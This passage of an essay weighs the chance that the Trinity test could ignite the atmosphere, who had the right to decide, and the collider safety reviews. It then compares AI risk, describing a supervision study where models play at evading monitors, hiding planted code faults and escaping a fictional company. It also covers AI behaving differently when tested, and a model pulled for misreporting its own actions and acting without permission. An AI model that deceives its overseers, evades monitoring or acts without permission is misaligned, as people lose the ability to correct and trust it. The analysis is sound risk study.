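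B also changes with events. When Compton and Oppenheimer met in 1942, they feared a German bomb. Germany surrendered two months before Trinity, and Ellsberg argued to Wiblin and Harris that, with Japan's defeat also certain, even a one in a million chance was unjustifiable. That chance amounts to about 2,300 expected deaths. *When Scientists Gambled with Mankind's Destruction* puts the death toll from a single night of conventional bombing in March 1945 at more than 50,000, and Japan's defeat, even if certain, could still have taken months. Counting only lives, Ellsberg is right only if the bomb did almost nothing to hasten the surrender, or if it cost more lives than it saved. But he is right that the reasons for accepting the risk in 1942 did not automatically apply in 1945.

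The risk to each person was tiny. Someone with a 1 per cent chance of dying within the year runs a risk of about 27 in a million each day, or three in a million in under three hours. Safety regulators often ignore risks of about this size. They can do so partly because the deaths they consider happen separately and most people survive. Ignition would have killed everybody at once, leaving nobody to recover or learn from the mistake.

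A limit of this kind also needs to cover a whole programme, because an official who approved each test separately could accept a large total risk while keeping every test below the limit. If 500 tests had each carried an independent three in a million chance of ending the world, the total risk would have been about 0.15 per cent, or nearly 3.5 million expected deaths. The risks of the real tests were not independent. If one explosion does not ignite the air, another like it will not either, so most of the risk lay in the first explosion of each new size.

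Fixing a limit in advance has the practical merit of stopping people who want to go ahead from deciding, once they have seen the risk, that it is low enough. This only works if someone can tell whether the risk is below the limit, and Compton's figure was too small for that. The illustrative risk of 1 in 100,000 from a flaw in the safety argument would alone have been more than three times the limit. The physicists had good reason to think the true risk was lower than 1 in 100,000, but they had no calculation that could have shown whether it was above or below three in a million.

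### People not yet born

The figure of 7,000 leaves out everyone born after 1945. Roughly ten billion people have been born since then, and none of them would have existed if the air had ignited. The table shows how the expected loss at three in a million grows as more future people are counted. The last two rows assume 100 million births a year.

| People counted | Number | Expected loss at three in a million |
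|---|---|---|
| Alive in 1945 | 2.3 billion | 7,000 |
| Also those born in the following 80 years | about 12 billion | 37,000 |
| Also those born over 10,000 years | about 1 trillion | 3 million |
| Also those born over a million years | about 100 trillion | 300 million |

With 100 trillion lives at stake, Compton would have needed a threshold of about 1 in 14 billion to keep the expected loss at 7,000. No argument about an untested bomb could have shown that the risk was that low.

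Philosophers disagree about whether to count this way. On one view, a future life counts as much as a present one, so nearly all the harm of extinction is the loss of future generations. On another, an act is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist can't be worse off for it. Someone who holds the second view could accept the figure of 7,000, perhaps adding something for the loss of everything people had hoped to leave behind.

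Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, tested these intuitions in 1984 by comparing peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He believed the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild, and civilisation might last for a very long time. In 1945 those survivors would have numbered 23 million. If Parfit was right, their survival mattered more than the lives of the other 2.3 billion, and a threshold calculated by multiplying a probability by the present population leaves out most of what is at stake.

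How much future people add to the expected loss also depends on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted. If humanity faced a 1 per cent chance every year of dying out for some other reason, about 10 billion future births would be expected, and the expected loss would be close to the second row of the table. If a German victory or a later nuclear war would also have harmed people for many generations, then B grows along with L. Counting future people therefore makes the threshold stricter only to the extent that extinction would harm them more than the dangers the project was meant to prevent.

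### Nazi rule as the alternative

Compton's best-known remark is about that comparison. In Buck's article, he calls ignition "the ultimate catastrophe" and says that he would sooner have accepted "the slavery of the Nazis" than gambled with the survival of mankind. Read literally, the remark rules out accepting any chance of ignition, which contradicts the limit of three in a million that Buck attributes to him later in the same article.

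Percy Bridgman, the Harvard physicist who worried about the underwater test of 1946, came close to the literal position that no risk was acceptable. He told Bethe that, to an outsider, the argument for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked exceedingly weak. But refusing to build the bomb would not have reduced the risk to zero. If Germany had been about to test its own bomb, that test would have posed the same danger to the atmosphere, whatever the Americans did.

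It was also not clear that the Germans would have ruled the danger out first. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without limit, and getting no final answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of the earth turning into a glowing star. According to Nautilus, this concern probably was not decisive, because the German physicists already thought they could not finish a bomb in time to affect the war, which Compton could not have known in 1942.

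Taken less literally, the remark ranks two outcomes, with extinction as the worse. A ranking can't supply a threshold by itself. Let E stand for how bad extinction would be, N for how bad Nazi rule would be, and q for the amount by which the bomb lowers the chance of Nazi rule. The risk of ignition is then worth running as long as pE is smaller than qN, which puts the threshold at

p = qN/E

Compton's remark implies only that N is smaller than E. If Nazi rule were a tenth as bad as extinction, and the bomb lowered the chance of Nazi rule by one percentage point, the threshold would be 1 in 1,000. For a threshold of three in a million with the same q, extinction would have to be more than 3,000 times as bad as Nazi rule. That is not absurd if Nazi rule would have ended after a few generations while extinction is permanent, but it is a much stronger claim than Compton made.

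The value of q also fell during the war. It may have seemed large in the summer of 1942, when Compton and Oppenheimer thought they might be in a race. It was zero after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and by Compton's own comparison the threshold was then zero too. By the time of the Trinity test, any case for risking ignition had to rest on what the bomb would do in the war against Japan or after it.

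## Who made the decision, and by what right

No known document records a decision to accept the risk of igniting the atmosphere. The physicists who had studied the question reported that there was no such risk, and the Army went ahead with Trinity because it wanted a working bomb. It is therefore easier to establish who had heard of the danger than who took responsibility for it.

### Who knew

At Los Alamos the question was fairly common knowledge. Samuel Cohen, who worked there during the war and later invented the neutron bomb, recalled a talk on the Super that Teller gave to a nearly full room. Someone asked whether the weapon might burn up the atmosphere. Teller estimated that they were safe by about a factor of ten. When someone asked about his nuclear data, he admitted with a grin that it might be off by a factor of ten. Cohen told the story decades later and meant it to amuse, but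 it fits the joking that Conant heard on the morning of the test.

By the evening before the Trinity test at the latest, General Groves knew of the concern that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. He wrote in his memoir that Fermi had annoyed him that evening by offering to take bets on whether it would.

Accounts disagree about whether anyone above Groves was told of the danger. Ellsberg argued in *The Doomsday Machine* that there was no evidence that the scientists ever raised it with civilian authorities. *When Scientists Gambled with Mankind's Destruction* makes the narrower claim that no record shows them telling any president. Serber, by contrast, remembered that the worry was mentioned in a document that went to Washington, and that officials there kept asking about it.

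Conant, a civilian whom Roosevelt had appointed to help direct wartime research, wrote notes on Trinity which show that he already knew of the question of whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere. He may have been one of Serber's unnamed readers. His superior, Vannevar Bush, had direct access to the president. The question therefore came within one or two steps of Roosevelt's office, but nobody has produced a document in which Bush or Conant passed it on.

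In Serber's story, officials asked whether the bomb could ignite the air, and the physicists told them it couldn't. There is no sign that the physicists ever asked an official whether a small remaining chance would be acceptable.

At least four men who knew about the ignition question had a good opportunity to raise it with Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War and civilian head of the Army, on 31 May 1945, less than seven weeks before the test. They spent much of that day with him at a meeting of the Interim Committee, which he chaired and had set up to advise on the bomb. Its members included Conant, Bush and James Byrnes, whom Truman had chosen as his personal representative. Oppenheimer, Compton, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence attended as scientific advisers. The notes of the meeting cover the size of future bombs, relations with Russia and the likely effect on Japan, but do not mention igniting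 the atmosphere.

Officials were willing to give the president alarming news. When Stimson gave Truman his first full briefing in April, he warned in a memorandum that atomic weapons might one day destroy "modern civilization" completely, but he didn't mention ignition there either.

The physicists probably kept quiet because they thought there was nothing to report. Advisers can't brief officials on every danger they have ruled out, and no evidence suggests that anyone ordered the physicists to hide this one. This explanation fits Bethe well but Compton less so, because Compton had stayed uneasy and was in the room with Stimson.

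A written assurance eventually reached the War Department. Teller's October 1945 letter to Fermi survives in the files of two of the Secretary of War's assistants, in a folder on the scientific advisers. In it, Teller gave his assurance about the Super and also remarked that the first test, more than three months earlier, had been riskier.

### The German comparison

In Germany, word of the danger reached Hitler, the head of state. Ellsberg emphasized this contrast with the United States, and in his interview with Wiblin and Harris he discussed how Hitler was more cautious than America about nuclear weapons.

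The evidence is Albert Speer's recollection that Heisenberg gave an unclear answer about a runaway chain reaction and that Hitler was displeased. In the longer passage Ord quotes, Hitler also joked that scientists might someday set the globe on fire, but said this would take a long time and he would certainly not live to see it.

As Ord points out, the Germans were worried about fission, whereas Teller had asked about fusion. The German question was easier, since neither air nor ordinary ground contains enough nuclei that neutrons can readily split. Heisenberg should have been able to say so in a sentence. Perhaps he was being careful because Speer was a powerful minister, or perhaps Speer, whose book came out about 25 years after the war, misunderstood or misremembered him. According to Nautilus, Speer and Hitler barely understood the science.

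The comparison therefore gives Hitler too much credit. He heard a garbled version of the danger, joked about it and, as far as Speer tells us, asked for no further study. The danger probably wasn't what kept the German project small, either. Still, the story shows that such a question could reach a country's leader despite wartime secrecy. It also shows that a leader gains little from hearing only that the experts are unsure. Truman could have used the information only if the physicists had also told him what they had calculated and how much they trusted the result.

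### The case for leaving it to the physicists

Nobody at the time had to defend the physicists' right to go ahead, because nobody challenged it. A defence of them would run roughly as follows:

1. Whether a bomb can ignite the air is a question of fact.
2. Only the physicists could answer it.
3. Their answer was that it cannot.
4. So they imposed no risk on anyone and needed nobody's consent.

Bethe's later insistence that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities" is a short version of the same argument.

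Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere was a question of fact, and no vote could have changed the answer. But in July 1945 the people at Los Alamos had to decide whether to explode one based on the evidence they had, without being certain.

Few people could have done the calculation, and secrecy reduced their number more than it had to. Rudolf Peierls and other British theorists who came to Los Alamos had taken no part in the Berkeley discussions, so they could have formed the independent team that Ord suggests without anyone new learning of the bomb.

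The closest thing to an outside check in the accounts of Trinity is a story told by Richard Hamming, a mathematician who worked with the laboratory's computing machines. Shortly before the test, a man asked him to check some arithmetic on what the man called the probability that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hamming found the arithmetic correct, but objected that the formulas for oxygen and nitrogen could not have been based on experiments at the necessary energies. The man replied that he wanted the arithmetic checked, not the physics. If Hamming remembered this correctly, somebody was still working on the problem in the summer of 1945, and the one person from another discipline who looked at it quickly found its weakest input but had no authority to act on it.

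The physicists had an argument that ignition was impossible, and it was very strong for a bomb of Trinity's size, but any argument can contain a mistake. Hawkins told Ellsberg that the physicists had not confirmed before the test that the chance was zero, and Teller wrote privately that they had been extrapolating. In July 1945 they could honestly have answered, "We are as sure as we can reasonably be." The claim that their answer was "it cannot" overstates this. The defence needs the stronger answer because it holds that consent was unnecessary on the ground that there was no risk at all.

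The physicists' answer turned out to be right. In one sense they endangered nobody, because the laws of physics had already ruled the disaster out. But people could still object to the decision, much as a stranger could object if a man checked that a revolver was empty, pointed it at her and pulled the trigger. Even if he checked properly and she was never in danger, he staked her life on his own checking without asking her.

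The defence can fairly reply that almost any act has some conceivable chance of ending in catastrophe, if only because our understanding of the world may be wrong. If every such act required everyone's consent, nobody could do anything, and refusing to build the bomb would have been just as impermissible as building it. There must be some level of doubt so low that people may ignore it.

The risk of igniting the atmosphere at Trinity was probably below any limit that most people would set. The physicists were better qualified than anyone else to calculate whether nitrogen would burn, but this gave them no special knowledge of how large a risk was acceptable.

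### If the answer had been 1 in 1,000

The difference between those two judgements is hard to see when the calculated risk is zero, because almost everyone accepts a risk of zero. It would be obvious if the physicists had calculated a 1 in 1,000 chance that Trinity would ignite the atmosphere. That is equivalent to 2.3 million expected deaths among the people then alive, about fifteen times as many as Nautilus attributes to the bombs dropped on Japan.

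If the calculation had shown a real chance of ignition, the question would still have been factual, and the physicists would still have been the only people able to estimate the likelihood. Yet almost nobody would say that they could therefore go ahead on their own authority. The defence that this was a factual question only physicists could answer gives no guidance about who should have decided in that case. Any right they had to proceed depended entirely on the answer they gave.

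Beside a lake in Michigan, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed that they would stop work on the bomb unless the theorists could rule ignition out. But stopping in 1942 would have meant giving up the American bomb while Germany might be building one, and so accepting a danger on behalf of everyone a German bomb could have threatened. The two physicists had no more right to make that choice than to make the opposite one.

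The earlier formula for weighing ignition against Nazi rule puts the highest acceptable risk of ignition at qN/E. The physicists could estimate the actual risk, p, but they had no special knowledge of how much the bomb lowered the chance of Nazi rule (q), or of how bad Nazi rule (N) and extinction (E) would be.

Estimating q required military intelligence. In November 1944 a mission under Groves captured papers in Strasbourg which indicated that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Groves kept the findings secret, although a few scientists at Los Alamos had already heard as much. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, learned it from a British colleague that autumn and resigned. So most of the people who could estimate p had an outdated idea of q, while Groves, who knew q, had to rely on others' estimates of p. There is no sign that anyone combined the two. Nobody was an expert on how to compare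 N and E, which is a reason to leave that comparison to people who answer to the public.

Similarly, a surgeon who puts the chance of death at 1 in 1,000 has to ask the patient before operating. If he can honestly say that there is no risk, he has no risk to ask about, so a surgeon who is eager to operate has a reason to round a small risk down to zero. The people who decided that the risk of ignition was too small to mention were also building the bomb, and Ord writes that the Manhattan Project's scientists, whose country would benefit greatly from it, "were vulnerable to motivated thinking". This doesn't show that Bethe rounded down. He seems to have believed from the start that ignition was impossible.

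### Secrecy, the president and the German surrender

A better defence is that the physicists had delegated authority. Roosevelt, an elected president, approved the bomb project in October 1941. He delegated the work to the Army, which delegated the science to Oppenheimer. Governments routinely leave technical safety to experts, including the safety of new bombers.

Authority of this kind covers only the dangers that the person granting it could have had in mind. Roosevelt gave his approval nine months before Teller raised the question of the atmosphere. People acting on someone else's behalf normally have a duty to tell that person if they discover that the task may carry a completely different kind of danger. A short conversation with Stimson would have fulfilled that duty.

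The physicists could not publish their calculation or send it to colleagues abroad because the project was secret. But secrecy neither explains nor excuses their failure to tell a man who already knew all about the bomb.

Even an informed president could have spoken only for Americans, who made up about 6 per cent of the people at risk. Ord writes that it was arguably "not for a single nation (let alone a handful of scientists)" to decide for everyone whether the checking had been thorough enough. The principle is hard to dispute, but nobody could have followed it in July 1945. Countries had signed the United Nations Charter less than three weeks before the test, and it was not yet in force. Consulting the world would also have meant telling Japan about the bomb.

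A more limited consultation was possible. Under a 1943 agreement, the United States needed British consent before using the bomb against anyone else, and British representatives gave it in Washington on 4 July 1945. The secret committee through which the two governments approved the bomb's use could have considered the risk of igniting the atmosphere at the same meeting.

Ord also discusses the unilateralist's curse. If several parties can each take a dangerous step alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Suppose five governments each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a test is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. The problem was small at Trinity because only one government could test a bomb in 1945, but the prospect of several nuclear programmes made it real for later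 tests.

The suggested remedy is to pool the estimates and act on the median, or to vote. Some of the same physicists had settled a question by vote before. In March 1939 Szilard, Teller and Fermi met in New York to discuss whether to publish papers on the chain reaction. Fermi wanted to publish, the other two did not, and he agreed to abide by the majority. Nobody has recorded a similar vote on the atmosphere. The physicists at Los Alamos would almost certainly have voted to go ahead, but a vote would have given anyone with doubts a chance to state them.

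The German surrender further weakens the appeal to wartime authority. Fear of a German bomb may excuse Compton and Oppenheimer for settling the matter between themselves in the summer of 1942. Three years later that fear had gone, and there had been plenty of time to tell someone. In the ten weeks or so between the surrender and the Trinity test, scientists in Chicago argued about whether to drop the bomb on a city, but there is no sign that anyone asked whether the reasons for accepting a risk to the atmosphere still applied.

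Telling Truman might well have changed nothing. He couldn't have checked the physics, so he would have asked Bush and Conant, who would have asked Compton and Oppenheimer and got the same answer. But he could have asked the British for a second opinion, or asked what the consequences of a month's delay would be. And someone voters could remove would have been responsible for the decision. Hamming remembered pacing the corridor after he had checked the arithmetic, until a friend told him, "Never mind, Hamming, no one will ever blame you." The friend was right. Accountability had to come before the test, because if the calculation had been wrong, nobody would have been left to blame anyone.

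### Bridgman's letter and Bethe's article

The best surviving objection by a scientist outside the project is Percy Bridgman's letter to Bethe, which reached Groves in March 1946, while the Navy was preparing the Crossroads tests at Bikini Atoll. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he argued that even the best human intellect lacked the imagination to foresee "what might happen when we push far into new territory". He added that to an outsider the case for taking the slightest risk looked very weak.

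The first of these arguments is too broad. It would rule out every experiment under new conditions, including Bridgman's own work at record pressures, because nobody can show that they have imagined everything. His point about outsiders is better. People who can't follow a calculation have to judge it by who did it, what they stood to gain and whether anyone capable had tried to refute it. An outsider in 1946 had little reason for confidence on those grounds, even though the physics was good. The physicists could have given outsiders more reason for confidence without changing the calculation.

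Bridgman worried less about the sea exploding than about the public later finding out how casually scientists had treated the possibility. He thought the public's reaction might end in "the destruction of science itself". He was partly worried about his own profession, but his concern gives scientists a practical reason to seek outside review even when they are certain of the answer.

There is no clear evidence that his letter changed the tests. Bethe's article, "Can Air or Water Be Exploded?", appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists two days after the letter went to Groves. The article was an improvement on what had happened before Trinity. Bethe gave reasons as well as an assurance, and he relied largely on nuclear physics published before the war, so any competent physicist could look for a mistake. He also published four months before the underwater test, while there was still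 time to object.

But the article came from one man who had helped to build the bomb, and readers had no independent review to compare it with. They also could not see the caveats in LA-602, which Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had not yet written and which stayed secret until the 1970s. The Navy exploded the underwater bomb on 25 July 1946. LA-602 is dated 14 August, so if Bridgman's letter did prompt it, the full answer came twenty days after the test that had worried him.

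### The collider reviews

Half a century later, physicists had to answer a similar question in public. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, smashes the nuclei of heavy atoms together at close to the speed of light. According to Mirsky in a Scientific American podcast, the scare began in 1999, when a reader of the magazine wrote to ask whether the machine might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but he mentioned another, slightly more plausible danger, a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself.

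The Sunday Times reported the story on 18 July. The next day, according to Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears*, Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, announced that responsible scientists had found "no chance" of a disaster. He also appointed a panel of four to examine the question. Physics Today's *Experts Dismiss Doomsday Scenarios for RHIC* names the members as Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek. None of them worked for Brookhaven, but Busza led one of the experiments that would use the collider.

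The panel's report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, dismisses black holes because the relevant quantities are "absurdly small". It discusses strangelets at greatest length and argues that a dangerous one would require four separate conditions. It also relies on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been striking other matter for billions of years at energies no collider can match. If such collisions could destroy a planet, there should be visible signs of it. Jaffe and his colleagues posted the paper in October 1999, revised it twice and published it in a physics journal the following year.

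This is better evidence than the physicists had in 1945, because something close to the experiment had already happened in nature. Bethe had a similar argument about hot gas, based on the stars, but no cosmic process had exposed air to the conditions of a nuclear explosion.

The panel's conclusion that existing evidence "firmly excluded" a catastrophe left open how small a chance of catastrophe would be acceptable. An upper limit of one in 50 million, for example, would allow up to 120 expected deaths among the six billion people alive in 1999. No laboratory would get permission for an experiment that it expected to kill 120 bystanders. The true risk may be far below such a limit, or zero, but then the case for going ahead depends on a judgement about the physics, not on the limit alone.

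The same debate arose before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up in 2008 at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN chose reviewers who did not work on the LHC's experiments, though most were CERN staff. By then critics had found a gap in the argument from cosmic rays. Anything a cosmic ray creates in the Earth keeps moving very fast and might pass straight through, whereas two beams meeting head-on could leave a black hole moving slowly enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered this in 2008 with a calculation about white dwarfs and neutron stars. These stars are so dense that they would stop even a fast black hole, and their survival showed that any such black holes must be harmless or grow extremely slowly. The argument did not rely on the standard theory that tiny black holes evaporate, which nobody has confirmed by observation.

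| Event | Who answered the question | What outsiders could read beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Trinity, July 1945 | Physicists building the bomb | Nothing |
| Underwater test, July 1946 | Bethe, and Teller's group after the test | Bethe's article |
| RHIC, 2000 | Four physicists chosen by the laboratory's director | The full review |
| LHC, 2008 | Physicists outside the experiments, mostly CERN staff | The full review and the work on dense stars |

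### Whether secrecy makes scientists more candid

On this record, openness seems to have improved the checking. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, drew nearly the opposite conclusion in June 2008. *[SEQ RERUN] LA-602 vs. RHIC Review* summarises his post as arguing that LA-602 was a genuine discussion of the risks and the RHIC review was "a work of public relations".

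Yudkowsky objected to how the reviewers had worked, though he was not afraid of colliders. He argued that nobody had really investigated, because everyone knew beforehand what the RHIC panel was supposed to conclude. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had written for other scientists, marked where they were extrapolating, and ended by admitting that air might burn in some way they had not considered. He thought modern scientists could not risk such an admission, because the public would treat any acknowledged risk as a scandal and they would lose their funding. He concluded that the only way to get an honest assessment was to classify the whole project and keep the report from the public for fifty years.

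Some evidence supports his view of the pressures. Jaffe said in a 2002 interview that no scientist who understood the physics had thought RHIC posed the slightest threat, and that the laboratory had asked Wilczek to join the panel "to pay the wages of his sin" for raising the subject of strangelets. Publicity could also be dangerous. In 1994, after two physicists had published an article about an earlier accelerator that had prompted similar fears, the FBI put them on a watch list of possible targets for the Unabomber, who sent bombs to scientists.

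But the two reports differ less than Yudkowsky suggested. LA-602's abstract opens by stating that no self-propagating reaction is likely to start, though he wrote that the report doesn't begin by asserting a conclusion. He also misquoted its closing admission of a "distant probability" as a "distinct possibility", which makes its writers sound much more worried than they were.

Their candour also came late. By August 1946 five atomic bombs had exploded without igniting the atmosphere, and the report could no longer affect the decision to go ahead with Trinity. LA-602 therefore can't show that secrecy makes scientists candid before a decision. The documents from 1943 to 1945 that could have shown this are missing or unpublished.

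Some commenters on Yudkowsky's post offered another explanation for the difference in tone. Teller and his colleagues could mention doubts freely because the government would pay for a weapons programme anyway, while the RHIC panel had no such security. If so, scientists might be equally frank in public when admitting doubt did not threaten their funding. Another commenter pointed out that a secret assessment leaves society unable to decide whether the risk is worth taking, unless it hands the whole decision to a committee that meets in secret. Yudkowsky agreed that he had no solution, and claimed only that a classified analysis was better than none, other things being equal.

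That more limited claim is reasonable, and it is compatible with public review, since physicists could write a frank internal analysis first and then publish it. If the work had stayed secret, only insiders could have found the gap in the cosmic-ray argument, and they might have missed it.

None of the published reviews gave outsiders a say in whether to proceed. Richard Posner, an American federal judge, complained in a 2004 book that society was dealing inadequately with catastrophic risks, and used RHIC as an example. For its article *The End of the World As We Know It*, The Harvard Crimson asked Harvard physicists about his fears. One put the risk at "for all intents and purposes, zero", and another remarked that the subject should sell some books. Like Bethe, they answered with an estimate of the danger. In 2008 two opponents of the LHC asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop it. The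 court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction about two weeks after CERN had switched the machine on, without ruling on whether it was safe.

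## Whether AI developers can make a comparable calculation

In May 2025 Max Tegmark urged the companies building advanced AI to calculate the chance of catastrophe before going ahead, as he believed the Manhattan Project had done. Tegmark is a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said in The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). "They have to calculate the percentage." He had himself calculated a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He thought that if several companies agreed on a figure, it would create the "political will" for worldwide safety rules.

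The Manhattan Project's physicists never calculated a percentage chance of igniting the atmosphere, so Tegmark was asking the companies for more than the physicists had produced, in a field where much less is known. It is fairer to ask whether developers could produce anything as convincing as LA-602, which argued that the atmosphere would not ignite even on pessimistic assumptions.

### The Compton constant

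Tegmark and three of his students had just published *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which named the Compton constant. They define it as the probability that humans lose control of artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical system that outperforms people at every kind of thinking. They call the story about Compton apocryphal and give his figure as 3 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the number in Buck's article. Buck's number was a limit rather than an estimate.

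Most of the paper is about whether a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one. People could not check a superintelligence's work themselves, so they would have to rely on AI supervisors. Tegmark and his students treat supervision as a game between a Guard, which supervises, and a Houdini, which tries to evade supervision. They rate the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where the difference between two ratings gives the odds of winning. A player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven.

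The researchers tested 15 language models. Each model had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Each also received separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini in each of four games. The researchers then fitted lines to show how skill in each role rises with general ability.

The last part of the method is a chain. A trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the supervisor of a stronger one still. In the simplest case, Guards and Houdinis improve at the same rate. Let Δ be the gap in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini, n the number of equal steps in the chain, and d the Guard's advantage, in points, over a Houdini of the same general ability. The chance that every step succeeds is then

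p = [1 / (1 + 10^((Δ/n − d)/400))]ⁿ

Smaller steps are easier, but all of them have to succeed. If Δ and d are both 400 points, one step gives a 50 per cent chance of success, two steps give 58 per cent and three give 56 per cent. If the Guard has no advantage, one step gives 9 per cent and two give 6 per cent, so adding a step lowers the chance of success. The Compton constant would be one minus the highest value of p, if the game were a realistic model of supervision.

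### Where the 90 per cent may come from

With the lines they had fitted, the researchers calculated how often supervision would succeed across a gap of 400 points.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Supervision succeeds | Supervision fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault planted in a computer program | 10.0% | 90.0% |
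| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% | 90.6% |

The result for Debate is hardly better than the results for the other games, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

The Guardian doesn't explain how Tegmark reached 90 per cent, and the main text of *Scaling Laws* gives no overall probability of losing control. His number probably comes from two of the paper's four games, in which oversight fails about 90 per cent of the time. If so, the number depends on several conditions that the newspaper left out.

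The first is the gap of 400 points, which the researchers chose as an example. The chance of success is higher at smaller gaps and falls towards zero at about 1,000 points, but nobody knows how far a superintelligence would be ahead of its supervisor. A 400-point gap is also outside the range of the experiments. An online summary of *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* lists models with general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, so no two were more than 274 points apart. The researchers had to assume that the fitted lines continue without levelling off, much as the physicists had to extrapolate before Trinity.

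The games are also much simpler than real supervision. The researchers instructed the models to deceive but did not train them to. They tested single steps, then multiplied the results as if each step in a chain were independent. In Wargames a third language model narrated the story and decided who had won, so the 9.4 per cent depends partly on how hard that model made it to escape. Tegmark and his students acknowledge most of these limits. They write that someone would have to apply the method to more realistic settings before it could estimate the risk of losing control.

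Press accounts dropped this caution and also changed the outcome being estimated. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations* reported that Tegmark had found it 90 per cent likely that a highly advanced AI could threaten humanity. In the paper, the outcome is a Guard missing a planted fault and so losing a round of a game. The paper gives no probability for the further steps between that loss and a threat to humanity.

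Allowing for a mistake in the argument, as Ord and colleagues recommend, also has a different effect here. For the atmosphere, it raises a risk that the calculation puts at zero. Here the stated risk is already high, so the allowance moves readers back towards what they believed before. Suppose two people both think there is a one in ten chance that the games describe real supervision correctly. If they would otherwise put the risk at 5 per cent and 50 per cent, their new estimates are 13.5 per cent and 54 per cent. They are still about 40 percentage points apart, although both have accepted the same calculation.

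### Why nitrogen was easier

LA-602 rests on an established theory of how hot air loses energy. AI developers have no accepted theory for predicting from a system's training what it will do in a new situation, so they train the system and then test it.

In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after such tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to push ahead with a task without asking permission. The tests detected these problems, but OpenAI had evidently not expected a newer model to be worse. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, by contrast, could calculate how air would behave at 10 MeV without heating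 any.

They could also set an upper limit on an unmeasured cross section by using the size of the nuclei in its place. The closest equivalent in *Scaling Laws* is the point beyond which a player cannot improve. A superintelligence playing noughts and crosses against a competent child can do no better than draw. If supervising an AI had a limit like that, developers could assume that the AI plays perfectly and show that the supervisor still wins, much as LA-602 assumes that every close collision causes a reaction. But nobody knows where the limit is for persuading people or finding flaws in software, or whether a human supervisor would be anywhere near it.

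An AI system, unlike nitrogen, may also behave differently when it is being tested. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI now recommends that developers track whether a model recognises that it is being tested. A developer following LA-602's approach would have to assume the worst case, that a dangerous system will pass every test of its conduct and misbehave later. Good behaviour in tests would then not be evidence of safety, and the argument for safety would have to rest on what the system is unable to do.

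Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current AI systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. To do that, an AI would have to be much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, getting into real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. This resembles the physicists' argument that a bomb had too little energy to heat enough air, and I think it is the best reason for confidence that developers have. Both arguments hold only until someone builds something more powerful. The physicists could also calculate that Trinity fell short by a factor of more than a million, whereas AI developers have no unit for measuring how far a system is from being able to escape human control.

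### One test or many releases

Companies are also repeating the experiment. If every new system carries the same independent chance p of a permanent loss of control, and a new one arrives at intervals of τ, *Scaling Laws* gives the chance of still being in control after a time t as

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

and from this its authors derive a half-life, the time after which control is as likely to have been lost as kept. With a new system every six months and a 10 per cent risk each time, the half-life is a little over three years. At 1 per cent it is about 34 years. At three in a million it would be more than 100,000 years.

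How well the formula fits depends on the source of the risk. If 10 per cent is the chance that a particular system evades its supervisors by bad luck, the chance of surviving ten releases is 35 per cent. If it is the chance that the whole method of supervision is worthless, one severe test would reveal this, and the chance of surviving ten equally severe tests is still 90 per cent. Nuclear explosions of the same size carried the second kind of risk, because physical laws don't change between tests. Releases of AI systems are probably somewhere in between. The companies reuse their methods, so a success is some evidence that those methods work, but each new system is more capable than the last, which makes its release more like the first test of a bigger bomb. AI developers have no equivalent of the general argument that Weaver and Wood eventually supplied for bombs of every size.

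### Estimates from near zero to near certainty

People in the field call their guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe p(doom). Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put his at 99.99 per cent, according to Axios. Elon Musk has said about 20 per cent, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said between 10 and 25. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, thinks a catastrophe is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, has said 10 to 20 per cent, but told CNN that anybody who gives such a number "is really just making a wild guess".

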